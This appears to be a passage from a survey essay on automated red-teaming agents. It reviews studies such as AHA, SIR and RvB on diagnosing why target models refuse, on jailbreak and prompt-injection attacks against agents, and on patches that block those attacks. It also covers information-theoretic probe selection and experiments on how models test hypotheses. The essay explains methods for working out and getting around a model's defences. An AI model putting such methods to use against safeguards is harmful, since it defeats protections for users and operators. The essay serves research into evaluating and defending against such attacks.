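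Someone could run the same kind of check on AHA by pairing records of runs with hypotheses from other runs and counting how many of those hypotheses the labelling sub-agent confirms. This would estimate the percentage in the left-hand column of the table above, a figure that Mao and colleagues do not report.

### Who decides that the explanation was right

Across all its experiments, AHA promoted 117 concepts, which had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications in total, a confirmation rate of 87%. But the promotion rule had already removed concepts with poor records, and the 85 falsifications don't include the 269 explanations AHA rejected. Another 69 concepts remained candidates. The 87% is therefore a poor measure of how often AHA's hypotheses were right when it first wrote them. The rejections do show that AHA discards many of its ideas, although in most of these cases the target seems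 to have simply refused or ignored the attack.

The language model that writes the hypotheses also assigns all these labels. It is Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code experiments and GPT-5.5 in the Codex ones. It sometimes rejects an explanation even though the judge has recorded a success, so the labels don't simply copy the judge's verdicts. For DeepSeek under Codex, some of the rejected explanations came from attacks that had worked for a different reason.

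Confirmations can also outnumber successful attacks. In another DeepSeek experiment under Codex, 33 of 100 attempts succeeded, but the promoted concepts had 43 confirmations. Either some confirmations came from failed attacks, or at least one run confirmed more than one concept. AHA's rules allow a prediction to come true without a successful attack, which is why promotion requires at least one success.

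Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give some reason to doubt such labels. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 to find the wrong step in the records of 311 failed runs from a text-game agent. Each run was 30 steps long and contained one deliberately inserted error. The models found it in 56% to 59% of runs. That is far better than guessing, but a model that often misses where a run went wrong may also be wrong about why. AHA's labeller has an easier job in one respect, because it starts with a specific hypothesis to check, but this may also bias it towards confirming that hypothesis.

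AHA has better evidence than an agent that sees only replies. Its labelling sub-agent sees the target's messages, the tools it used and what they returned, and on one benchmark its reasoning text. If a hypothesis depends on whether the target checked someone's authority, the record can show that it looked up the relevant information. Even a full record of actions can miss things the target considered without using a tool or writing them down.

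### Results on new cases

Mao and colleagues tested AHA in 18 settings, combining three benchmarks, three models and two harnesses. The AgentHazard benchmark sends the target a series of messages that together ask for something harmful. AgentDyn uses prompt injection, the kind of attack GPT-Red mainly trained on. DTap includes both kinds of attack, in simulated workplace software such as customer and medical databases.

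In each setting, AHA developed its concepts on one group of cases. The researchers then froze the concepts and tested them on 90, 56 or 98 held-out cases, depending on the benchmark. For each case, a language model chose one concept and wrote a single attack based on it, without feedback, so a success could not come from repeated attempts. On AgentDyn and DTap, ordinary programs checked the outcome, so no language-model judge could inflate the score. AgentHazard used a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

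AHA's ASR averaged 47.0% across the settings. The best of the five search methods was AutoRISE, which repeatedly rewrites an attack program and reached 32.8%. AHA beat every search method in 17 of the 18 settings. It also made fewer attempts on the target during development, with 594 under Claude Code and 634 under Codex, while the other methods made at least 826 and 917 respectively. These totals exclude the computation AHA used for hypotheses, labels and audits.

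| Benchmark and harness | AHA (ASR, %) | Best search method | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, Claude Code | 77.4 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| AgentHazard, Codex | 74.8 | 64.5 | 54.8 |
| AgentDyn, Claude Code | 25.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| AgentDyn, Codex | 20.2 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| DTap, Claude Code | 47.6 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| DTap, Codex | 36.7 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

The last column gives the results of replaying the attacks that came with the benchmarks. They average 37.0% over all the settings, higher than every search method except AHA, so AHA leads the strongest alternative by 10 points rather than 14. On DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than AHA under both harnesses, and they equalled or beat it in four of the six settings. They had an advantage because their creators wrote them for these specific cases.

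The methods also used different language models. AHA ran on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the search methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to develop their attacks. As a control, Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max, using DeepSeek as the target. AHA then tied with the best search method on AgentHazard, at 70.0%, and led by 10.7 points on AgentDyn and by 1.0 on DTap, or one case in 98. With Opus 4.8, AHA had scored 85.6% on the same AgentHazard cases, so its large lead there came from the stronger model.

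The control is not perfectly even. It leaves out AutoRISE, which had scored 56.1% on DTap, against 53.1% for AHA with Qwen. But the other methods' scores are the same as in the main comparison, where Opus 4.8 appears to have written their final attacks, which would have put AHA at a disadvantage.

These scores do not show whether the explanations were correct, because nobody labelled the hypothesis as confirmed or falsified on held-out cases. Each concept also contained an attack template, which could be useful even if the explanation beside it was wrong. The paper reports no control with shuffled explanations.

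The concepts are also less specific to their targets than one might expect of a diagnosis. On AgentHazard under Claude Code, concepts developed against DeepSeek succeeded on 86.7% of cases against MiniMax, while those developed against MiniMax itself succeeded on 75.6%. This suggests that the DeepSeek concepts describe weaknesses that both models share. But the MiniMax concepts succeeded on only 43.3% of cases against Kimi, compared with 71.1% for concepts developed against Kimi.

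Mao and colleagues write that a failure on a new target means either that the enabling condition was absent or that the explanation was wrong. It could also mean that the model wrote a poor attack. To tell these apart, a tester needs to check the condition without attacking, for example by inspecting whether the new target's software requires authorisation.

### Removing the falsifier and the critic

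Mao and colleagues also removed parts of AHA one at a time in all 18 settings. Removing the falsifier had the largest effect, lowering ASR by an average of 13.36 points. Without it, AHA averaged 33.6%, hardly better than AutoRISE's 32.8%, so nearly all of AHA's lead over search depended on the falsifier.

However, without the falsifier, AHA lost the advance commitment and also promoted successful attacks without checking the record to see whether they had worked for the predicted reason. The fall in ASR could come from losing the commitment, the comparison with the record, or both. A narrower test would keep the comparison but have the sub-agent write its hypothesis after the run. If ASR fell by a similar amount, the timing of the hypothesis would explain the loss.

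Repeated confirmation mattered less. When AHA promoted a concept after one successful attack, average ASR fell by only about 4 points, and it rose in two settings. A concept that has worked once for the stated reason seems nearly as useful for attacks as one that has worked three times, although three successes are better evidence that the explanation is true.

Removing the critic lowered performance by about 6 points on average, but the effect varied widely. With MiniMax under Claude Code on AgentHazard, the success rate during development barely changed, from 74.00% to 72.46%, while ASR on held-out cases fell by 17.78 points. The number of concepts that succeeded on at least one held-out case fell from ten to seven. The development results alone would have missed these losses. In three other settings, AHA did slightly better without the critic. The paper does not report repeated runs of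 the same setting, so some of these differences may reflect chance in what AHA discovered.

### Repairing the supposed cause

All the tests so far change the attack and watch the target. A developer can do the reverse, keeping the attack the same and changing the target. If a diagnosis says that condition $E$ makes attack $a$ possible, removing $E$ should stop the attack. The size of the effect is

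$$P(\text{success} \mid a,\, do(E=1)) - P(\text{success} \mid a,\, do(E=0)).$$

This is stronger causal evidence than another successful attack because it tests the condition directly. A new attack based on the same concept may differ from earlier ones in many ways, any of which could explain why it worked.

*CausalFlow* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary mistakes by agents. It replaces one step in a failed run, lets the agent continue from there and checks whether the outcome changes. In tests on more than 3,000 problems, it found a repair for 42.7% of the failed runs. Such a repair shows that changing the step was enough to rescue the run, but the step may not have been the original mistake, because a good enough correction late in a run can make up for an earlier error.

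Mao and colleagues grouped their concepts into eight families, seven of which occurred on AgentHazard, and wrote a patch for each of the seven. One requires the operator's authorisation before any privileged change. Another compares the combined effect of the target's actions with what its task permits. They wrote the patches from the development evidence, then tested them by replaying the same 540 held-out attacks from the same starting state. With all the patches active, average ASR fell by 41.11 points, from 76.1% to 35.0%. A drop this large could not plausibly be due to chance, so the patches stopped many of the attacks.

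A patch can work even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, especially if the patch is broad. Suppose a tester thinks an input filter blocks a question about how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill". If the developer removes only that word from the filter's list and the target then answers, that strongly supports the diagnosis. If the developer switches off the whole filter, the target will also answer, but the filter might have been reacting to something else.

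Some of AHA's patches are broad. A rule that blocks every unauthorised privileged change will stop any attack that depends on one, whatever persuaded the target to attempt it. The patches also use policies and a list of permitted resources supplied by the operator, which the original target may not have had. Part of the improvement could come from this extra information.

Llama Guard 3, a general defence that screens incoming messages, reduced average ASR to 49.4%, which is 14.4 points higher than with the patches. A general increase in caution is therefore unlikely to explain the patches' whole effect. However, the patches could block actions, while Llama Guard could only block messages, so the two differ in more than whether they target a diagnosed cause. Llama Guard also did better than the patches in two of the six combinations of model and harness, by 3.3 points each time.

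A more demanding test would also apply each patch to the attacks of every other family. If the diagnoses are right, a patch should stop its own family's attacks much more often than the others. Mao and colleagues say they replayed all the attacks under each patch, but their published results by family cover only the attacks each patch was meant to stop. Another control would be a patch that adds a similar check on something irrelevant, to test whether any interruption at that point disrupts the attack. It would also help to measure how often the patched targets still complete legitimate tasks, since a patch that blocks nearly everything would lower the attack success rate without confirming any diagnosis.

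Some patches worked less well than others. For one family, ASR fell from 100% to 78% on Kimi and from 79% to 58% on DeepSeek, though these figures come from only 9 and 19 attacks respectively. Either the diagnosis missed something that made the attacks possible, or it was right and the patch failed to remove the condition. A developer would have to read the records of the attacks that still succeeded and check whether the supposed condition was present to tell which.

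## Choosing the next attempt

Controlled comparisons, retests and repairs all use queries, and an agent with ten attempts per case cannot run every test it might want. It has to choose between the attempt most likely to succeed and the one that would reveal most about the defence. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) studies this choice in a version of the game Battleship, where on each turn a player either fires at a hidden square or asks a yes-or-no question about the board. Firing may score a hit now, while asking can make later shots more accurate. In red-teaming, one prompt can do both, because a reply may be a success and also evidence for or against an explanation, but the best prompt for one purpose is often poor for the other.

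### Expected information gain

Statisticians measure what an experiment should teach by its expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to Lindley in 1956. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a tester gives hypothesis $h$ the probability $p(h)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h).$$

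It is 0 bits when the tester is certain and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits when three hypotheses are equally likely. The expected information gain of an attempt $a$ is the expected fall in entropy, averaged over the replies $y$ that the target might give:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\text{hypotheses} \mid y, a)\big].$$

The earlier example had three possible explanations: the word "kill" triggers refusals, the topic triggers them, or the target refuses such questions by chance. The tester considers them equally likely and can send one of two questions. Test A is "My computer has frozen, what should I do?" Suppose the target would answer it with probability 0.8 under all three explanations. Test B is "How do I stop a Python process?", with the same probabilities of an answer as before.

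| | Word trigger | Topic trigger | Chance refusal | Average success | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits |
| Test B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.35 bits |

If the target answers test B, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, as in the earlier example. If it refuses, they become 0.07, 0.60 and 0.33. Either result reduces the tester's uncertainty by about 0.35 bits, to an entropy of 1.23 bits. Test A leaves the entropy at 1.58 bits because its result is equally likely under every explanation, so even repeated successes with test A would not show why the target refused the original question.

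Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, give an equivalent formula that is often easier to calculate:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(y \mid a) - \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[H(y \mid h, a)\big].$$

The first term is the tester's uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if they knew the right explanation. For test B, the difference is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits. The second term matters because a question that the target answers half the time under every explanation is as unpredictable as test B but doesn't help the tester tell the explanations apart. An agent that picks attempts only because it is unsure of the result may be measuring noise.

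A result that is either an answer or a refusal yields at most 1 bit of information on average. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies the same quantity to what the attacker can see of a reply to bound the number of queries an attack needs. In this example, the tester would need at least five questions as informative as test B to remove nearly all of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

### When a short budget favours test A

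If the tester only wants an answer and has one attempt left, test A is the better choice because it succeeds 80% of the time, against 50% for test B. Test A is also better with two attempts. If repeated tries are independent, using test A twice succeeds 96% of the time, while using test B and then test A succeeds 90% of the time. A failed test B makes the word trigger less likely, so repeating test B would succeed only about 29% of the time, but knowing this doesn't help the tester because test A is still the better next step.

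Learning the cause of a refusal is worthwhile only if it improves enough later choices. Suppose the tester has more refused questions of the same kind and can make one attempt at each, using either approach. Starting with test B instead of test A means 0.3 fewer expected successes on the first question. If the word is the cause, replacing it succeeds with probability 0.9 on later questions, which is 0.1 better than test A. Under the other two explanations, test A remains better. Even if test B revealed the cause with certainty, the average gain would be only 0.1/3, or about 0.033 per later question, so the tester would need more than nine later questions to outweigh the initial loss. Test B is much less conclusive than that, so the real number is higher.

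Dutta and colleagues prove the general rule that gathering information before acting is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss from the final decision is greater than the loss from gathering the information. They also describe a simplified attacker that scores each attempt by its chance of success plus $\lambda$ times its expected information gain, then picks the attempt with the highest score. With the numbers above and information measured in bits, this attacker would choose test B only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.85. The right $\lambda$ depends on how many attempts remain and what the tester wants. A developer who needs to know which part of a filter to repair may reasonably prefer test B even on the last attempt.

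Security testers also have to decide whether to pursue unlikely options. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents that look for ways to break into computer systems, recommends dropping these options when time is short, but keeping them with a smaller share of the budget when the aim is discovery.

### What red-teaming agents maximise instead

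No published red-teaming agent seems to calculate expected information gain over explanations of a refusal. The nearest is probably RACE, which Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*. RACE uses a language model to estimate how much each candidate question would reduce uncertainty about the target's answer to the harmful request, not about the target's defence.

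Other agents explore to find out what works. *RedTWIZ* (2025) and *Red-Bandit* (2025) treat the choice between attack strategies as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Some bandit methods give a bonus to strategies they have seldom tried, so that a few unlucky results do not rule out a good one. In RedTWIZ, unlucky results may have led one planner to neglect a good strategy. That planner, which usually repeated the strategy with the best results so far, tried the neglected one only 7 times and succeeded 4 times. Three other planners tried it 27 to 36 times and succeeded more than 80% of the time. This kind of exploration reduces uncertainty about success rates, but a tester can know every strategy's success rate and still not know what causes the refusals.

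The same applies to methods that predict scores. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) picks the prompts expected to improve most on the best score so far. *Value Probes* (2026) uses the target's activations to predict what score each branch of a conversation could still reach. It also notes that in Petri, a tool for auditing models, a language model reads the text to decide which conversation to pursue. Metis also uses a language model to choose, with instructions aimed at success.

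One reason for the gap is that the calculation needs the probability of each reply under each explanation, and nobody knows these probabilities for a real target. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), which presents an agent that asks questions to reach a diagnosis, describes expected information gain as the rationale for its method. The agent instead scores each question by how much it covers, because it has no model of the likely answers.

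Language models could estimate the missing probabilities, and some evidence suggests this would help. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained one model to state its beliefs about a scientific question and another to simulate experimental results, then used both to calculate which experiment to run. This yielded more information per experiment, with the clearest advantage in two of three scientific domains and a statistical tie for best in the third. Better calibrated beliefs, meaning probabilities that more closely match how often claims prove true, improved the choice of experiment only when the system explicitly calculated the expected gain. If this carries over to red-teaming, telling an agent to choose an informative prompt may achieve little without that calculation. But Dutta and colleagues point out that choosing the most informative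 test at each step is not always the best long-term plan.

### SIR's lessons from failed attempts

An agent can also get more from each attempt by applying what it learns to later cases. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which tests agents that write code, stores only its successes. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns from its failures instead. Its targets are computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate a computer with mouse, keyboard and typed commands. It uses prompt injection, planting text in a forum comment that the target reads while working for a user.

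SIR starts with eleven general ideas that the researchers wrote, and combines some of them for each attempt. After a failure, a language model called the analyser reads a short summary of what happened. It makes one call to diagnose what stopped the attempt and another to turn the diagnosis into a general lesson. SIR adds the lesson to a shared library, removes near-duplicates and keeps the five lessons with the highest predicted effectiveness. Every later attempt can use these lessons, including the first attempt on a new task. Unlike AHA, SIR can keep a lesson that has not yet worked.

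The tests used 50 tasks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark for computer-use agents, with up to ten attempts per task. Programs checked the state of the system afterwards, such as whether a file still existed or a service was running, so a persuasive reply alone could not pass as a success. An attempt counted as a success only if the target both carried out the harmful action and finished the user's own task. SIR had no access to the target's weights or system instructions, but it saw the target's replies, its actions and any reasoning the interface returned.

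| ASR (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, up to ten attempts, no lessons | 34 | 10 | 8 |
| Original tasks, up to ten attempts, with diagnosis and lessons | 54 | 24 | 28 |
| Held-out tasks, one attempt, no lessons | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| Held-out tasks, one attempt, with the saved lessons | 48 | 20 | 26 |

On the original tasks, diagnosis and lessons added 10, 7 and 10 successes out of 50 on the three targets. The tasks are not independent, because one good lesson can help with many of them, but gains of this size on all three are still unlikely to be chance. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also depend on the order of the tasks, and they did not repeat the experiment in a different order.

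For the held-out tasks, the researchers froze the library and switched the analyser off. The 50 cases all used one user request that had not appeared during discovery. With one attempt per case, the saved lessons added 8 to 20 points, so they are useful beyond the cases that produced them. The test is still fairly narrow, since the cases share that request, come from the same benchmark and place the planted text in the same kind of forum comment.

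The lessons also seem to account for more of the gain than diagnosing the task at hand. On Opus 4.6, SIR's 27 successes took an average of 1.2 attempts each, so at least 21 came on the first attempt, when SIR had lessons from other tasks but no earlier failure on the same task to diagnose. The version without lessons had only 17 successes in up to ten attempts.

### What the attempt limit controls for

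Both versions were limited to ten attempts per task, so extra attempts on the target cannot explain SIR's advantage. The version without lessons probably used more attempts in total, because SIR stops working on a task once it succeeds. But the version with lessons made two additional model calls after every failure and had more text to work with when it wrote the next attempt, so the comparison does not control for computation.

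The version with lessons also had new ideas, while the other kept recombining the original eleven. Xiong and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of the lessons. That is reasonable for the lessons as a whole, but the experiment does not show that the diagnoses made them useful. A language model might have produced equally good ideas without seeing any failures. To test this, the researchers could have asked the analyser model for the same number of new ideas, with the same number of calls, but shown it either no failed attempts or failures from an unrelated benchmark. The held-out results do not settle the question either, because only one of the two versions had the additional ideas.

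SIR did better than MUZZLE, an earlier method that Xiong and colleagues adapted to the same tasks. MUZZLE also learns from failed runs but keeps nothing from one task to the next, and its ASR was 14%, 8% and 6% on the three targets. Both methods used the same attacker model and the same limit on attempts. The result fits the idea that carrying lessons between tasks helps, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

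Xiong and colleagues also caution, "Not every failure reflects a refusal or a defense." The target might never have acted on the planted text, or it might have hit an unrelated technical problem. Under SIR's scoring, an attempt also fails if the target carries out the harmful action but does not finish the user's task, which happened in three of the 50 Opus 4.6 cases and two of the 50 Gemini cases. The analyser is nevertheless told that the target did not perform the harmful action and asked which defence or behaviour blocked it, so it may name a defence that played no part.

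The frozen-program question could go wrong in the same way. If the connection drops before the target answers, an agent that treats every missing answer as a refusal may conclude that the word "kill" triggered a filter. Before explaining a failure, an agent should therefore distinguish at least refusals, ignored requests and technical faults. According to Xiong and colleagues, an earlier system called EVA distinguishes refusals from ignored requests.

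### When the target changes between rounds

Lessons and diagnoses both depend on the defence staying the same. But developers repair defences, sometimes because of what a red-teaming agent has found, and a correct diagnosis can then become wrong. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with an attacking agent and a defending agent over four rounds. The target was a small open model, Qwen2-7B, behind a filter that judged prompts by a set of written rules. After each round, the defending agent read the successful attacks and added rules to block similar ones.

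In the first round, the filter stopped none of the attacks, and each success took an average of 1.50 attempts. By the last round, the attacker failed on 45% of the harmful requests, and each success took an average of 11.09 attempts. That average excludes the requests on which it failed. If the attacker used all 30 permitted attempts on each of those, it made about 36 attempts per success in the last round. The attacker was the same in every round and started each one afresh, so the changes to the filter probably caused the increase. Later versions of the filter also blocked more of the attacks that had worked in earlier rounds, and false alarms on harmless prompts remained rare.

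These results show that attacks go out of date. They do not measure how long a diagnosis stays accurate, because the attacker kept no diagnosis from one round to the next. But if an agent had correctly worked out in the first round which prompts the filter missed, the same repairs would have made its diagnosis out of date by the fourth, because the rules it described would no longer have existed.

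Huang and colleagues describe the attacker as having a belief about the defence whose entropy never rises from round to round. The agent does not calculate this belief, and the claim is doubtful when the defence keeps changing. New evidence about a fixed defence reduces uncertainty on average, but a repair makes some of the old evidence irrelevant, so the tester should become less certain. Suppose a tester has reached 0.85 for the word trigger after three answers, with an entropy of about 0.6 bits, and then learns that the developer has updated the filter. If there is a 50% chance that the update left any of the three explanations equally likely, the probability of the word trigger falls to

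$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.59,$$

and the entropy rises to about 1.4 bits. Repeating the "kill" and "stop" questions, which would have taught the tester little before the update, is now worth the queries.

Simple counts of past results adjust too slowly when the target changes. Under AHA's formula, a concept with eight confirmations would keep a score of at least 0.6 through five later falsifications, even if a repair had already removed the weakness. An agent could instead record the date and model version of each result and give less weight to results from before a known change. Outsiders often don't know when a commercial target has changed, so the agent also needs to repeat a few old questions occasionally. These repeats use attempts that could have gone towards a new success, but without them the agent may keep choosing prompts to suit a defence that the developer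 has already replaced.

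## How well language models discover hidden rules

To form a diagnosis and choose a test for it, a language model must be able to infer a rule from a few replies. Zhou and colleagues never compared Metis's beliefs with the defences they had installed, so their results show little about how well models can infer such rules. Puzzles with a known answer measure this ability more directly, because researchers can check the model's conclusion and see which questions led to it.

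### Reverse-engineering a black box

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave models three kinds of black box. The first was a short program that turns a list of whole numbers into a single number. The second was a rule for strings of letters, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was an equation from economics that scores baskets of goods, where the model could submit two baskets and learn which scored higher. Most of the results are for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

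In the passive version of the task, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples and then stated the rule. Geng and colleagues compared it with algorithms that approximate Bayesian inference, which weigh many candidate rules by how well they fit the examples. With very few examples, GPT-4o did better than the algorithms on the programs and letter strings, possibly because it started with good estimates of which rules were likely. But its scores peaked at around 10 examples, while the algorithms kept improving on all three tasks, so GPT-4o failed to use much of the information in the examples.

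GPT-4o scored higher on all three tasks when it could choose its own queries. After 10 random examples, it had up to 50 rounds in which to try new inputs or check predictions. In one case, the hidden rule required equal numbers of As and Bs, followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o started with only part of this rule, tried strings with other proportions and used the rejections to work out the rest. Writing an analysis before querying also raised its score on the letter strings from 24.1 to 34.7.

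The data that GPT-4o collected were less useful to other models. When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o's queries and results to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama did about as well as it did with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than when it chose its own queries. Even a fresh copy of GPT-4o did worse with the same data than the copy that had collected them.

One likely reason is that a model chooses queries to test its own current guess. Suppose an agent is deciding whether "kill" or "Python" triggers a refusal, and asks "How do I kill a Java process?" A refusal points to "kill". The same refusal wouldn't help a second agent decide between "kill" and a ban on technical support, because either rule would cause it. However, the models that received ready-made data also didn't get the written analysis that had accompanied each stage of the search. Some of the loss could come from having less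 text to reason with, so the experiment doesn't show how much comes from not choosing the queries.

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later tested 19 models on a wider range of problems. Its 96 black boxes included ciphers, logic circuits, mechanical systems and opponents in games. In most tasks, a model had 10 or 20 queries and then had to predict what the box would do with new inputs. A diagnosis should also make such predictions possible. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged more than 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues found that all the models were poor at planning their queries and adapting them to what they had learned. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

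### Positive and negative tests

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people test their guesses. He showed each participant the numbers 2, 4, 6, said that they followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was that the numbers increase. A participant who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits the rule, and become more confident in the wrong answer.

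*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of Wason's experiment, in which people tried to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers. Of the 29 participants, 6 were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right first time had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it. For those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

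Positive testing means proposing examples that fit one's guess, and negative testing means proposing examples that don't. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that positive testing can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. Many psychologists had taken it as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support rather than counter-evidence. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations between the guess and the true rule.

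Suppose an agent believes that a target refuses only questions containing "kill", when it actually refuses questions containing any violent verb. If the agent asks about killing weeds, killing time and killing a Python process, the target will refuse every question, as the agent expects. Because the agent's guess is narrower than the true rule, only a question without "kill" can expose the mistake. If the target refuses "How do I beat egg whites?", for example, "kill" can't be the only trigger.

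Now suppose the agent believes that every violent verb triggers a refusal, when only "kill" does. The agent would expect the model to refuse the egg-white question, so asking it is a positive test. If the model answers, the agent's guess is wrong.

| The agent's guess | The true rule | What can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill" | Any violent verb | A refusal of a question without "kill", such as the one about egg whites |
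| Any violent verb | "Kill" | An answer to a question with a violent verb, such as the one about egg whites |
| "Kill", on any subject | Any violent verb, in questions about computers | An answer about killing weeds, or a refusal to explain how to execute a script |

A negative test can also be uninformative. "How do I stop a frozen program?" contains no violent verb, so the target should answer it whether the rule covers "kill" alone or all violent verbs.

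### How models test their guesses

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for language models. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new set of numbers, for up to 45 rounds. They ran 80 games with each of eleven set-ups. In five set-ups the model answered directly, and in six it first wrote out its reasoning.

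Success rates at discovering hidden rules ranged from 6% for the small Qwen3-8B model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every set-up, most tests fitted the model's current guess, and between 12% and 42% contradicted it (percentages converted from the published ratios).

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two kinds of instruction that psychologists had developed for people. With "think in opposites", the model has to pick a property of its last test and reverse it, for instance by trying decreasing numbers after increasing ones. With "dual goal", it has to find two rules, one for the sets labelled DAX and one for the sets labelled MED. The MED sets are those that break the original rule, but they no longer look like failures because the model has to find a rule for them too.

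The table covers the six set-ups with reasoning. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the share of tests that contradicted the model's guess.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (13%) | 36% (26%) | 40% (35%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (16%) | 48% (21%) | 58% (29%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (12%) | 61% (35%) | 60% (44%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (24%) | 46% (32%) | 50% (38%) |
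| QwQ-32B | 50% (26%) | 59% (27%) | 58% (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (40%) | 78% (43%) | 78% (44%) |

Averaged across the two kinds of instruction, success in these set-ups rose from 42% to 56%. In the five set-ups without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with "think in opposites" but fell to 13% with "dual goal". Telling a model to look for counter-evidence may therefore help little if the model has no chance to reason about the instruction.

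These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the model the same. But they don't show that contradicting tests account for the whole gain. With the instruction to "think in opposites", QwQ-32B's success rate rose by 9 points while its share of such tests hardly changed. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, although its share of contradicting tests fell from 33% to 12%. A model can also improve by thinking of better guesses or drawing better conclusions from the same replies.

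Some of the benefit carried over to another puzzle. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on examples of tests written under the "think in opposites" instruction, then gave them the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. In this test, certain objects switch on a machine, and the player has to find out which ones and whether one of them is enough or all are needed together. The trained models did better than the originals, even without the instruction. This puzzle is closer to diagnosing refusals than Wason's is, since a target may refuse a question because of one word or only because two occur together. Training helped less than giving the instruction directly, which raised Qwen3-32B's success from 57% to 86%. The instruction is similar to AHA's requirement to name a falsifier, and removing that requirement also lowered performance.

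*FALSIFYBENCH* uses categories instead of numbers. A player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a kind of bird) and a tarsier, and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Bertolazzi and colleagues always drew the examples from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so that players would tend to start with too narrow a guess. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model not trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. Reasoning did not help the smallest models, and GPT-5-Nano found only 12% of the rules. Negative tests made up 73% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 18% to 34% for the models not trained to reason. Jhaveri and colleagues found a much lower share in older models, so not all language models strongly prefer positive tests.

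Models that used more positive tests tended to find fewer rules (a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models). Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the primary driver of success, but this goes further than their evidence. They did not change how any model tested its guesses, and a model that has already guessed the right category can more easily produce a useful negative test. The games were also designed in a way that favours negative testing. It could be a disadvantage in games where the first guess is usually too broad.

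Failed games often included guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games had at least one. These guesses may have wasted turns, but they could also be a result of failure, since a model that hasn't found the rule keeps playing and eventually tries unlikely ideas. A guess about a particular word is more plausible for refusals, where such a rule can be correct. In the experiment described earlier, models were trained to refuse more often when a question contained "kill" or "drug".

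### Diagnosing failed runs

Some benchmarks test diagnosis on the records of real AI agents. For one, described in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people read 170 failed runs and marked the first mistake from which the agent did not recover. They also assigned each mistake to one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or running into a safety block. On a sample of 30 runs, three people working independently agreed closely.

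The diagnostic system AgentRx uses the tool descriptions and the record of a run to write rules that a correct run should satisfy. It checks each step against these rules and gives the violations to a language model, here GPT-5, which picks the decisive step and its category. The table compares this method with having GPT-5 read the record without the list of violations.

| Kind of run | Median steps | Correct step: GPT-5 alone | Correct step: AgentRx | Correct category: GPT-5 alone | Correct category: AgentRx |
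|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 30% | 43% | 31% | 47% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 | 80% | 83% | 59% | 66% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Mixed, from two earlier collections | 10 | 52% | 62% | 47% | 59% |

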